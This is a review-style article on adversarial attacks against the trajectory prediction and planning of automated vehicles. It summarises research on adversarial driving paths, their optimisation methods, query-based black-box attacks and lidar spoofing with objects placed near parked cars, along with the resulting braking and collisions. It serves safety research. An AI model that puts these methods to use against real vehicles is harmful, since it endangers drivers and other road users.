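# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction and motion planning in automated driving

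## How automated vehicles predict and plan, and why these steps are counted on as safeguards

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that software drives for all or part of a journey. The software works in stages. The first stages interpret data from cameras and other sensors, and the last stages steer and brake. In between, *trajectory prediction* forecasts the positions of nearby road users over the next few seconds from their recent positions and often a map. The *planner* then decides what the automated vehicle itself, which engineers call the *ego vehicle*, will do.

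An adversarial attack on prediction or planning manipulates the road, the sensor data or the map to make the forecast or the plan wrong. The software keeps running, and many of these attacks involve no break-in to the vehicle's computers. Researchers first studied attacks on object detection, such as stickers that hide a stop sign from a camera, and turned to prediction only later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) describe their attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* as the first on trajectory prediction to respect real-world constraints. Much of the work on planners uses two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, because anyone can inspect their code.

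### One car in the next lane

Suppose the ego vehicle is keeping to the right-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway while another car drives some way ahead in the left lane. The first step, detection, takes in camera images, radar data and point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a class such as "car". Each box describes one instant and does not link the car in one frame to the same car in the next.

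Tracking links the boxes detected around an object from one camera frame to the next. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, the tracker receives the boxes, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual mechanism. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a moving state from noisy measurements, extrapolates a car's last position and velocity to the next frame. The tracker matches a new box to the extrapolated one, mostly by how much they overlap, and corrects its estimate. It then outputs a history of the car's positions and its current speed.

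The prediction module takes that history, often together with the lane map, and outputs one or more future paths. Apollo's *Class Architecture and Overview* describes a format in which one obstacle may have several predicted trajectories, each with a probability. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* documents an older rule-based module that predicts whether a car will stay in its lane, move left or move right. The module compares the car's distance from the lane edge and its recent sideways movement with fixed thresholds. The default values should detect a lane change about one second before the car crosses the line. The neural networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked instead learn from recorded traffic how past positions relate to future ones. Either kind of module might give the car in the left lane a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of moving right, into the ego vehicle's path.

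*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the layers that industrial systems typically use for the next step, planning. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning receives the forecasts, the traffic light states and the ego vehicle's own position and speed, and decides how to drive, in this case whether to hold speed or slow down and let the other car in. Local planning works out the exact path and speed. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, behavioural planning passes on a rough path, with points about a metre apart and a speed for each, plus the limits of the area in which the vehicle may drive. Local planning turns this into a trajectory that usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. A validator checks the trajectory and passes it to the control module, which steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it.

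Some systems combine these steps. An end-to-end planner is a neural network, or a chain of jointly trained ones, that turns sensor data into a driving path. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* allows for such designs and already offers one learned planner as an option at launch. The rule-based chain remains the default in version 2.0.0, and the same validator checks the output of both.

### Measuring a bad forecast

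Researchers score a forecast by its distance from what the road user went on to do. Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the true position at point t of a forecast with n points. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

ADE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n  and  FDE = eₙ.

If a three-point forecast for the left-lane car misses by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, its ADE is 1.0 m and its FDE is 1.5 m.

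Neither number measures the direction of the error, which can matter more than its size. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, lanes are around 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has about a metre to spare on each side. If the final error of 1.5 m is along the lane, the forecast places the car slightly too far ahead or behind, and the ego vehicle has little reason to react. If the error is to the right, where the ego vehicle is driving, the forecast places the car half a metre inside the ego vehicle's lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear separately. They treat a deviation of half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as likely to change what the ego vehicle does. Most researchers still use the older measures, ADE and FDE. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*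 (2024) covers 17 papers, most of which report these measures, and concludes that they cannot show how an attack affects the vehicle.

Results also depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test computes the vehicle's plan once, or scores it on recorded data, so nothing the ego vehicle does can change the scene. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle keeps replanning as the scene unfolds, usually in a simulator. If the prediction module wrongly forecasts a cut-in for a tenth of a second and the planner brakes at 4 m/s², a test on recorded data counts this as a failure. In a closed loop, the ego vehicle loses 0.4 m/s, about 1.4 km/h, before the next forecast corrects the plan. A closed loop can also make the effect of an error worse, because braking puts the vehicle somewhere it never was in the recording, and other drivers react to it. Zhang and colleagues computed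 their main error figures on 100 recorded scenes from each of three datasets. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) adds simulations in which the attack makes the ego vehicle leave the road or hit other vehicles, which is better evidence of danger than an error in metres.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level attacks, which make one neural network err, from system-level attacks, which make the whole vehicle violate its functional or safety requirements. A model-level attack does not always cause a system-level failure. The paper cites earlier work in which attacks on a model left the vehicle's behaviour intact, largely because they ignored physical properties such as steering rates, acceleration limits and the mounting of the sensors. The taxonomy is based on 21 papers,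 filtered by venue and relevance from 9,748 search results.

### Why engineers expect the later steps to absorb errors

Detectors often make mistakes, many of them harmless. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that whether a perception error is critical depends on the driving function downstream. Perception is also hard to specify on its own, because traffic law governs how a vehicle behaves but doesn't specify how accurately a detector must place a box. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) therefore starts from the planner and treats an object as relevant to perception if the minimum requirements on driving behaviour call for an action in response to it. This reasoning relies heavily on the steps after perception, and engineers have concrete reasons for relying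 on them.

Tracking keeps an object in the system's record when the detector briefly misses it. Jia and colleagues use a recommended setting for a camera running at 30 frames a second, in which the tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after its last matching detection and starts a new track only after 6 frames of steady detection. An attacker who tries to erase the left-lane car by hiding it from the detector must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. If each frame were an independent trial with a 98% success rate, the chance of doing so would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. At 90% per frame, it would be about 0.2%. Jia and colleagues knew of no attack on detection that reached even 98%. Autoware has similar provisions. An interpolator keeps objects that a detector misses for a short time, and the prediction module keeps a history of crosswalk users so that a pedestrian who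 briefly drops out of detection stays in the forecast.

Prediction then draws on several seconds of history, which reduces the effect of a single wrong position. The size of the reduction depends on how many positions that history contains. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested receive two to three seconds of past movement, which is 15 positions in the highway dataset NGSIM but only 4 in the urban dataset nuScenes.

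The planner adds margins of its own. Wan and colleagues report that version 5.0 of Apollo treats every static obstacle as if it reached 0.4 m further into the lane than perception indicates, enough to cover a position error of a few decimetres. Behavioural planning also leans towards caution because of how engineers divide the work. Autoware's designers note that it decides without the result of the motion calculation, so that its decisions are "usually conservative". (The same caution can make a planner stop for harmless objects.)

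Planners also recompute their trajectory several times a second, so a wrong forecast affects the vehicle only briefly unless it recurs. The list of detected objects is updated frequently too. TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, has a tracker called *autoware multi object tracker* that updates the list ten times a second by default. The last safeguard is automatic emergency braking, which in Autoware uses point clouds and has to work even when localisation or perception fails.

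These safeguards work best against brief, random errors, but an attacker can choose errors that persist and point in the same direction. Jia and colleagues exploited the tracker's memory by slightly shifting a car's bounding box rather than just hiding the car. The attack lasted two or three frames on average, but the track kept a false sideways velocity after detection had recovered.

Engineers can also write their expectations of each module into requirements. *Robustness allocation* means dividing a vehicle-level requirement to withstand attacks among modules and showing that each module meets its share. In the scene above, an allocation might allow perception to lose the left-lane car for at most a given number of frames, require prediction to keep its sideways error below a given distance despite such gaps, and require the planner to avoid collisions and needless hard braking when forecasts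 are off by up to that distance. This approach comes from ordinary safety engineering. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes safety requirements on perception as bounds on uncertainty that keep the crash risk reasonable. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) listed breaking down requirements among their challenges. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a formal method for doing this. It starts from a bound on the probability that a misperception leads to a crash, and breaks it down into patterns of error that tests can count, such as missing an object within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames of a drive. Its argument assumes that all other components operate as designed.

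### What attackers can do, know and want

The most direct way to attack is with another car. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker computes a path in advance and drives it close to the ego vehicle, using software to control the car if necessary. Placing objects takes less skill. Wan and colleagues consider attackers who can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, or vehicles and pedestrians that follow the rules. Other attackers disturb the sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists spoofing, which feeds a sensor false signals, and jamming, which drowns out the real ones. A printed pattern on the back of a car can also mislead a camera-based detector, and the error then passes to prediction and planning. Altering the map can affect prediction and planning at once, because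 many prediction modules use its lanes to make forecasts and the planner uses them to bound the drivable area.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which small change to a path raises the prediction error most. A black-box attacker can only query the model or observe its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker uses a search procedure that moves ten candidate changes towards the most damaging ones found so far, for up to a hundred rounds. An attacker targeting a commercial vehicle may not even be able to query its model, and then has to rely on transfer, which means using an attack computed on one model against another. Wan and colleagues' search tool needs the planner's source code, but someone else who learns of a weakness it has found needs only the objects to exploit it.

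The obvious aim of an attack is a collision. Making the vehicle brake hard can work almost as well on a motorway, where it risks a rear-end crash. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's car drives straight on, but the ego vehicle predicts that it will change lanes and brakes to yield. Wan and colleagues study attacks that aim to stall the vehicle, which they call *semantic denial of service*, in which the planner stops the vehicle or gives up a needed manoeuvre although the road is clear and the software is running without a fault.

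An attacker can cause a crash without exploiting a flaw in prediction or planning, for example by swerving in front of the ego vehicle at the last moment or throwing a box into its path. Even with a perfect forecast and a faultless plan, the vehicle might not have had room to avoid the crash. Researchers therefore restrict what the attacker may do. Zhang and colleagues exclude "ruthless" driving by requiring the attacker's path to stay within a metre of a normal one and within the range of speeds and accelerations typical of recorded traffic. Wan and colleagues do not count a stop for an obstacle directly ahead as a vulnerability. One way to test for deception in simulation is to replace the module's output with the correct one and run the scene again. If the crash or stop no longer happens, the attack worked by deception.

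The boundary is less sharp than these rules suggest. A 1.7 m car centred in a 3.7 m lane has about a metre free on each side, so an attacker who uses the full one-metre allowance sideways drives with one side of the car on the lane marking. A careful human driver might slow down too, and slowing a little is reasonable, but braking hard on a motorway for a lane change that never comes counts as a failure of the prediction module.

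## Driving a car along a path that misleads the prediction model

A prediction module forecasts a car's movement from its positions over the last few seconds, so whoever drives the car controls part of the input. An *adversarial trajectory* is a drivable path that an attacker chooses to make the model's forecast wrong. Zhang and colleagues compute such paths by optimisation. Most later attacks keep this general scheme but change the search method or the set of allowed paths.

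### Searching for the path

The search starts from a normal path that the attacker's car could drive, written as a list of positions H. The attacker adds a random perturbation Δ, which shifts each position slightly, and then repeats four steps up to 100 times:

1. Scale the perturbation back until the shifted path obeys every limit on speed, acceleration and deviation.
2. Run the prediction model on the shifted path.
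3. Measure the error of the resulting forecast.
4. Change the perturbation so that the error grows.

At the end, the attacker keeps the path that caused the largest error. In symbols, the attacker looks for the Δ that maximises

E = [f(P₁, F₁) + … + f(Pₘ, Fₘ)] / m,

where m is the number of consecutive forecasts that the attack has to corrupt, Pₖ is the k-th forecast, Fₖ is the car's true movement over the same period, and f is an error measure such as ADE or FDE. Step 1 replaces Δ with θΔ, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which H + θΔ stays within the limits. Because one factor scales the whole path, a single position that breaks a limit shrinks the shift at all the others too.

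The limits allow no position to move by more than a metre. The car's speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. The resulting limit on speeding up or braking is 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes but 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape, a set of recordings from city traffic. Most of Zhang and colleagues' detailed results come from Apolloscape, where the limit is close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road.

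Step 4 depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker uses projected gradient descent, which moves all the coordinates at once in the direction that increases the error. A black-box attacker uses particle swarm optimisation, the search with ten candidates. On Apolloscape, the two methods caused very similar errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small search space. Models receive six past positions in that dataset, so the attacker chooses only twelve coordinates, all within tight limits.

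To fake a lane change, the attacker sets f to the average deviation in one direction:

D = [(p₁ − s₁)·r₁ + … + (pₙ − sₙ)·rₙ] / n,

where pₜ is the predicted position, sₜ the true one, and rₜ an arrow one metre long that points to the car's left. The product keeps only the leftward part of each error, and errors to the right count as negative. In ordinary traffic the two sides nearly cancel out. The average leftward error of GRIP++, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, was −0.01 m on Apolloscape without an attack and 2.65 m with one. Turning the arrow to the right, the front or the rear gives the measures for the other directions.

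### How far the forecasts moved

Zhang and colleagues attacked three open-source neural networks, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, which were among the best at the time. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, attacks on a single forecast raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast deviated by more than half a lane width, although this figure appears to include errors along the direction of travel, which matter less than sideways ones.

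Results for individual models and datasets differ widely from the averages. On Apolloscape, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m. On the highway dataset NGSIM, the ADE of GRIP++ rose only from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, but the model was already too inaccurate there to be much use. Accuracy in normal traffic didn't predict robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate model on all three datasets without an attack, yet FQA made smaller errors under attack on two of them. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifting the earlier ones has little effect.

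The attack is weaker when it has to mislead the model for several seconds. A path meant to corrupt one forecast can put all its shifts where they hurt that forecast most, but a path meant to corrupt every forecast for three seconds has to use the same positions as the history for six forecasts in a row. On Apolloscape, the attack raised ADE by 239% for a single forecast but by 142% over three seconds. The average sideways error fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m, and the share of attacks with a deviation of more than half a lane width fell from 53.6% to 22%. The three-second figures are a better measure of the danger on the road, because replanning soon corrects for one bad forecast.

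Even when Zhang and colleagues limited the shift in each position to 20 cm, ADE rose by 86%, and 27% of single-forecast attacks caused a deviation of more than half a lane width.

The attacker has to compute the path before driving it, without knowing what the surrounding traffic will do, but this matters little. In 75 scenes, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker predict other road users' movements with GRIP++ itself, and the resulting forecast errors reached 95% of those with perfect knowledge of these movements. Removing every other road user from the scene also made no clear difference to the error, so the forecast for a car depends mostly on that car's own path.

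### A lane change that never comes

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the attacker's car drives alongside the ego vehicle, in the lane to its right. When the attacker's car follows its normal path, the GRIP++ forecast is off by 0.18 m sideways. The attacker then looks for a path within half a metre of the normal one that pushes the forecast to the left for three seconds. On this path, the average leftward error rises to 1.27 m, seven times as large, while the car stays in its lane.

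The average error of 1.27 m is below the half lane width that Zhang and colleagues treat as dangerous, but errors usually grow towards the end of a forecast. If the error grows evenly over the six points, the last point would be about 2.2 m too far left. A car in the middle of its lane has about a metre between its side and the lane line, so the forecast would put its side more than a metre inside the ego vehicle's lane.

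In the first three forecasts, the predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's path. Under Apollo's planning logic, the ego vehicle tries to stop before the crossing point, which would take a deceleration of 12 m/s². This is more than Apollo permits in normal driving or ordinary tyres can deliver. The three forecasts span about a second. Even at 8 m/s², a second of braking cuts the vehicle's speed by 29 km/h, and a driver close behind might not react in time.

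Two further examples use the same method. In one, the attacker's car moves into the ego vehicle's lane along a path that makes the model predict it will go straight, so the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In the other, the attacker's car drives about 10 m ahead at a slightly unsteady speed, which raises the average rearward prediction error from 0.22 m to 2.99 m. The ego vehicle slows down because the model wrongly predicts that the car ahead will brake.

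Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a faked lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the ego vehicle braked. Apollo's predictor was a recurrent neural network that received two seconds of history with ten positions per second, so the attack isn't limited to research models with sparse data. But these are all single cases, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often an attack leads to hard braking.

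### Whether a car could drive these paths

An adversarial trajectory is useful only if a real car can follow it. Cao and colleagues object that many of the earlier paths don't meet this condition. They reran Zhang and colleagues' search on 150 nuScenes scenes and found that, depending on the model, 9% to 14% of the resulting paths curved more sharply than a car can steer.

The earlier limits restrict sideways acceleration, which equals the speed squared divided by the turning radius. At walking pace, about 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a turning radius of 1.1 m, whereas an ordinary car needs about 5 m. Cao and colleagues also criticise limits taken from dataset statistics because the largest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. That criticism is less convincing for this dataset, since a limit set at three standard deviations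 is 2.6 m/s².

A second difficulty is that nuScenes records only two positions a second. Many different movements fit between two points half a second apart, and some of them are impossible to drive. Cao and colleagues therefore first reconstruct a denser path that passes through the recorded points. Their attack, AdvDO, then changes the car's controls instead of its positions. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. With acceleration a, path curvature κ, speed v, heading φ and a short time step Δt, the next state is

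v′ = v + aΔt,  φ′ = φ + vκΔt,  x′ = x + v cos φ Δt,  y′ = y + v sin φ Δt.

The search adjusts the acceleration a and the curvature κ within the limits of a real vehicle, and the equations of motion then give the car's positions. Besides the prediction error, the objective includes penalties for coming close to other road users, for straying more than about a metre from the original path and for extreme controls.

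Cao and colleagues compared this method with the earlier search, both in its original form and with corrected limits. They attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a newer model at the time. The average displacement errors, in metres, were as follows:

| Model | No attack | Earlier search | Earlier search, corrected limits | AdvDO, final state fixed | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
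| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With corrected limits, the earlier search barely raised the error. AdvDO found much more damaging drivable paths under realistic limits, so the small increase was due to a weak search and does not show that the models are robust. The search may have been weak partly because it used a single scaling factor, which means one sharp bend is enough to shrink the entire perturbation.

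The comparison may also be unfair to the earlier method. For Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues had reported that the attack raised ADE by 153%, from 2.69 m to 6.81 m. When Cao and colleagues reran it, ADE rose by 35%. They used different scenes and allowed 30 rounds of search instead of 100, but it's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, attribute the earlier method's weakness to local optima, meaning paths that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Their search first looks for a damaging path without checking whether a car could drive it. It then simulates a car that follows this path by steering towards a point two seconds ahead, with a limit on how quickly the steering can change. The simulated car travels at the scene's average speed, so it misleads the model by steering, with little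 braking or acceleration. ADE rose by 120% and FDE by 82% across five combinations of model and dataset.

Yin and colleagues report that no path from their method needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration. About 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' search needed more than 6 m/s², which they take as the limit for an ordinary car. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial paths change acceleration unusually often, which smoothing and detection can exploit. An attack at nearly constant speed largely avoids this pattern.

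A path that a car can drive may still look odd to people. Cao and colleagues showed five licensed drivers 50 of their paths, drawn on a map. On average, the drivers thought 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. This suggests that an attacker could drive most of these paths without appearing to break the rules, but five people's judgments of drawings are weak evidence of what drivers would notice on the road.

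### From a wrong forecast to a crash

Cao and colleagues also connected an attacked prediction model to two planners. One follows fixed rules and keeps to the middle of its lane. The other samples many possible paths and uses model predictive control, which optimises the vehicle's movement over the next few seconds. In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan. In the closed-loop test, it replanned every half second while the attack misled six consecutive forecasts. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 150, that ended in a collision or with the ego vehicle off the road:

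| Planner | Collisions, open-loop | Collisions, closed-loop | Off road, open-loop | Off road, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved most of these counts, but the rule-based planner still collided in 8% of scenes and the more flexible planner in 5%, which is far too many for a vehicle on a public road. The rule-based planner never left the road because its design doesn't allow it to, but this also kept it from dodging oncoming cars. The more flexible planner avoided more collisions but left the road in 15% of scenes even with replanning.

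These figures are hard to apply to real traffic for two reasons. Cao and colleagues give no counts for the same scenes without an attack, so the planners themselves may have caused some of the failures. The other vehicles also replayed recorded movements and could not react. In one published example, the ego vehicle stops because of a false forecast and another car hits it from behind. A human driver in that car might have braked in time. But the attacker's car could not react either, and a real attacker could adjust to the ego vehicle's movements.

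### Which future the forecast should match

Part of the measured error may come from the scoring method rather than the model. Suppose a recorded car drives straight, and the attack bends its last second of movement before the forecast to the left. The model forecasts that the car will continue left. The usual score compares this forecast with the recording, in which the car went straight, so the error is large. But a car that has started to swing left may have to continue that way for a moment, in which case the forecast is right.

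Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*. AdvDO's results fit it. When Cao and colleagues prevented the attack from changing the car's position or motion at the moment of the forecast, the ADE of AgentFormer with a map reached 2.23 m instead of 3.39 m. Sound forecasts also depend on the car's state at that moment, so the difference doesn't show how much of the larger error is spurious. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the problem by checking their limits across three recorded positions on either side of the changed stretch.

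Schumann and colleagues instead let the attack change the car's controls both before and after the forecast. The car must stay close to its original route throughout, so it still carries out the manoeuvre its driver intended, and the score compares the forecast with a future the car could drive. They tested the attack on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. The model received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds.

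The ADE was 0.115 m without an attack. It rose to 4.05 m when the attack could shift positions without regard to vehicle dynamics, and to 3.07 m with Zhang and colleagues' search. It reached 1.03 m when the attack changed the car's controls, and 0.25 m when the car's future path also had to stay close to the original route. Most of the increase in error therefore disappeared once the paths were realistic. The remaining error was still more than double the error without an attack, but 25 cm is unlikely to make a planner brake.

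The position-based paths in this test were physically unrealistic. Their average acceleration exceeded 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, and their average curvature corresponded to a turning radius of less than 5 cm. The sampling rate explains much of this. Shifting one position by a distance d changes the acceleration calculated there by up to 2d/Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. At two positions a second, a 20 cm shift can add 1.6 m/s², which is plausible in normal driving. At ten positions a second, the rate in this test, it can add 40 m/s². Zhang and colleagues' limits were meant to rule out such values, but Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the limits were too loose because the simulator data includes several crashes with extreme accelerations. The comparison therefore makes the earlier search look worse than a test on ordinary traffic would.

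The same work includes an attack that barely changes the forecast. The attacker's car turns into the ego vehicle's path, but its earlier movement is so close to that of a harmless turn that the model still forecasts the harmless turn. When the attack changed the car's controls, 72% of the generated paths led to a collision. The largest shift in the observed part of the path averaged 5 to 7 cm, and measured against the harmless turn, the forecasts were about as accurate as without an attack. An attack of this kind would not show up in a ranking by ADE.

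I doubt that this is a flaw in the prediction model. If two approaches to the intersection differ by a few centimetres and one ends in a crash, no model can reliably tell them apart from the approach alone, and a human driver would be surprised too. Schumann and colleagues chose the moment when the ego vehicle could only just stop before the intersection, so a planner that waits for a predicted collision has no time left. A planner could still slow down earlier because the other car could turn across its path, regardless of which path the model predicts as most likely.

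### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

An attacker without a copy of the ego vehicle's prediction model may have to compute the path on a different model and rely on the attack transferring. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between their three models and found that 90% of the transferred paths raised the prediction error at least somewhat. They scored each transfer by dividing the error on the target model by the error on the model used to compute the path. Paths transferred to FQA scored 61% and 65%, while paths transferred to Trajectron++ scored only about 16%. Even 16% overstates the attack's effect, because the score includes errors that the target model would have made anyway.

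In Cao and colleagues' tests, paths designed to mislead one model still caused at least 77% of the added error in another when both were versions of the same network, such as AgentFormer with and without a map. Paths also transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, but less well. An attacker would therefore gain a lot from knowing which type of model a manufacturer uses, even without access to its parameters.

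*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces what the attacker has to know in a different way. Its search needs only a yes-or-no answer after each attempt, such as whether the forecast moved at least 2 m to the left. The search starts from a random path that already has the desired effect, however conspicuous, and moves it step by step towards the normal path. Each round first tries a step to another path about as far from the normal one, then a step closer to it. The search keeps a step only if the answer is still yes. In one example, most of the improvement came within the first 24 queries.

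With at most 1,000 queries per scene, attempts to fake a manoeuvre succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against GRIP++ and the version of Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41% against the version with one. An attempt counted as successful only if it shifted the forecast far enough and its path passed a check on vehicle dynamics. Attacks that aimed only to make forecasts worse raised ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value. The gap between the two versions of Trajectron++ suggests that the map makes the model more robust. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, a map also lowered the ADE under attack, from 8.73 m to 6.81 m.

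Getting the yes-or-no answer requires access to the predictor's forecasts. To know whether a forecast moved 2 m to the left, an attacker has to compare it with the car's true future path. A driver on the road can see only whether the ego vehicle brakes or swerves, and can't repeat the same scene a thousand times. DTP-Attack makes it easier to attack a predictor that somebody can run on a test bench, perhaps one taken from a purchased vehicle, but the attacker still needs that access or a similar model to practise on.

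### Newer models and real vehicles

Most of these figures come from tests on older models. Trajectron++ dates from 2020 and GRIP++ from 2019, though Li and colleagues still used both in 2026. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on later designs. It presents a common test framework with twelve datasets, a range of prediction models, and built-in attacks on positions and on controls. Schumann and colleagues found that state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to targeted attacks by other road users. They also point out that slight differences in how researchers calculate a metric can change the reported results considerably, which makes it hard to compare error figures from separate attack papers.

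*EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compresses a path into a few numbers that represent features such as following distance and the intention to turn, changes those numbers and converts them back into a path. Its objective also draws the forecast towards a point in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, where a predicted car is most likely to make the ego vehicle react. The paper reports success rates, from 250 tests per model, of 89.2% against VectorNet and 87.6% against TNT, two well-known predictors from 2020. Against Traj-LLM, a 2024 predictor built on a pre-trained language model, the rate was 41.6%, and average displacement error (ADE) rose from 1.88 m to 3.11 m.

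Their comparison with older attacks is unreliable. For VectorNet, they list an ADE of 2.34 m and an FDE of 4.78 m under Zhang and colleagues' search, and 1.88 m and 3.89 m with corrected limits. Cao and colleagues had published the same four numbers in 2022 for a different model, AgentFormer, on a different dataset. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The success rates may be sound, but the ADE and FDE figures can't show that the new attack is stronger than the old ones.

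Bai and colleagues then tested the attack on a real car running Autoware with TNT as its predictor. The attacking cars existed only in a simulation linked to the car. On a straight road, the predictor forecast something like a U-turn by the attacking car, and the real car made an emergency stop. On a curve, the real car broke traffic rules and stopped. At an intersection and a T-junction, false forecasts reduced the area that the car's software treated as safe to drive in. The test shows that a wrong forecast can cause a complete driving system to stop a real car, but Bai and colleagues do not say how many runs they made or how often the attack failed.

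Tests on recorded data leave out the hardest part of the attack. The attacker's car would have to follow a path whose effect depends on shifts of a few decimetres, made at the right moment next to a moving target. The tests also leave out the errors that the ego vehicle's sensors and tracker would add before the path reached the predictor. None of these works had a physical car drive an adversarial trajectory past a physical automated vehicle, and none attacked the predictor of a commercial driverless service. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the need to drive one specific path as a reason for placing objects near a car instead, so that errors in perception mislead the predictor.

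## Attacks that reach prediction and planning through perception and maps

An attacker can also corrupt the position history or the map that a prediction model receives. Such an attack can even centre on a parked car.

### From a shifted box to a false forecast

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a car parked at the right-hand kerb. As long as the detector puts the car's box in the same place in every lidar scan, the tracker's history shows a stationary car, and the model predicts that it will stay there. An object next to the car then causes the detector to place the latest box 0.5 m further left, so the history shows the car moving towards the road. With two positions a second, as in nuScenes, the apparent sideways speed is 1 m/s. A model that simply continued this movement would put the car 3 m further left after three seconds, in the ego vehicle's lane.

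The shifted box would still count as a good detection. If the car is 1.7 m wide, the box covers about 70% of its width. The tracker smooths out part of the jump, but the rest remains in the position and velocity it outputs. Jia and colleagues exploited this weakness with camera images.

Altering the latest observed position of another vehicle distorted its forecast path more than altering an earlier one in tests of two predictors. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave each predictor five past positions of the vehicle and altered one at a time, trying to bring the forecast as close as possible to the ego vehicle's planned path. Without an attack, the forecast and the planned path were 6.3 m apart on average. Altering the latest position cut this distance to 2.7 m for Trajectron++ and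 3.9 m for AgentFormer. Altering any one of the four earlier positions left AgentFormer's distance at 5 m or more. Trajectron++ processes positions in order and relies heavily on the last one, while AgentFormer measures all positions relative to the latest, so an error there affects the whole history.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, describes each attack as a chain of errors from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour. In its chain for objects that disturb the lidar, false detections lead to a displaced box, then to a planning error, and finally to braking, acceleration or a lane change. Whether a displaced box causes a planning error depends on the scene. In the example above, a shift to the right would only have made the car seem to head for the pavement.

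### Cardboard beside a parked car

Lou, Zhu and colleagues used this mechanism to build an attack with ordinary objects. The attacker drives a lidar-equipped car past the parked car and records the scene, then simulates small objects at many places around the parked car and notes where the detector puts the box each time. In 100 nuScenes scenes with 500 placements each, the box mostly moved by less than a metre along each axis, and sometimes its heading reversed.

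The attacker next chooses an *attack point*, a place on the road where the ego vehicle should make the false forecast. A gradient-based search looks for a box error that objects can cause and that brings the forecast close to the ego vehicle's planned path at that point. The search averages over a range of approach speeds because the attacker can't know how fast the ego vehicle will be going. Finally, the attacker looks up which object placement produced the most similar box error and tries nearby placements to improve the match. If the attack succeeds, the predictor forecasts that the parked car will pull out, and the planner brakes or swerves to avoid it.

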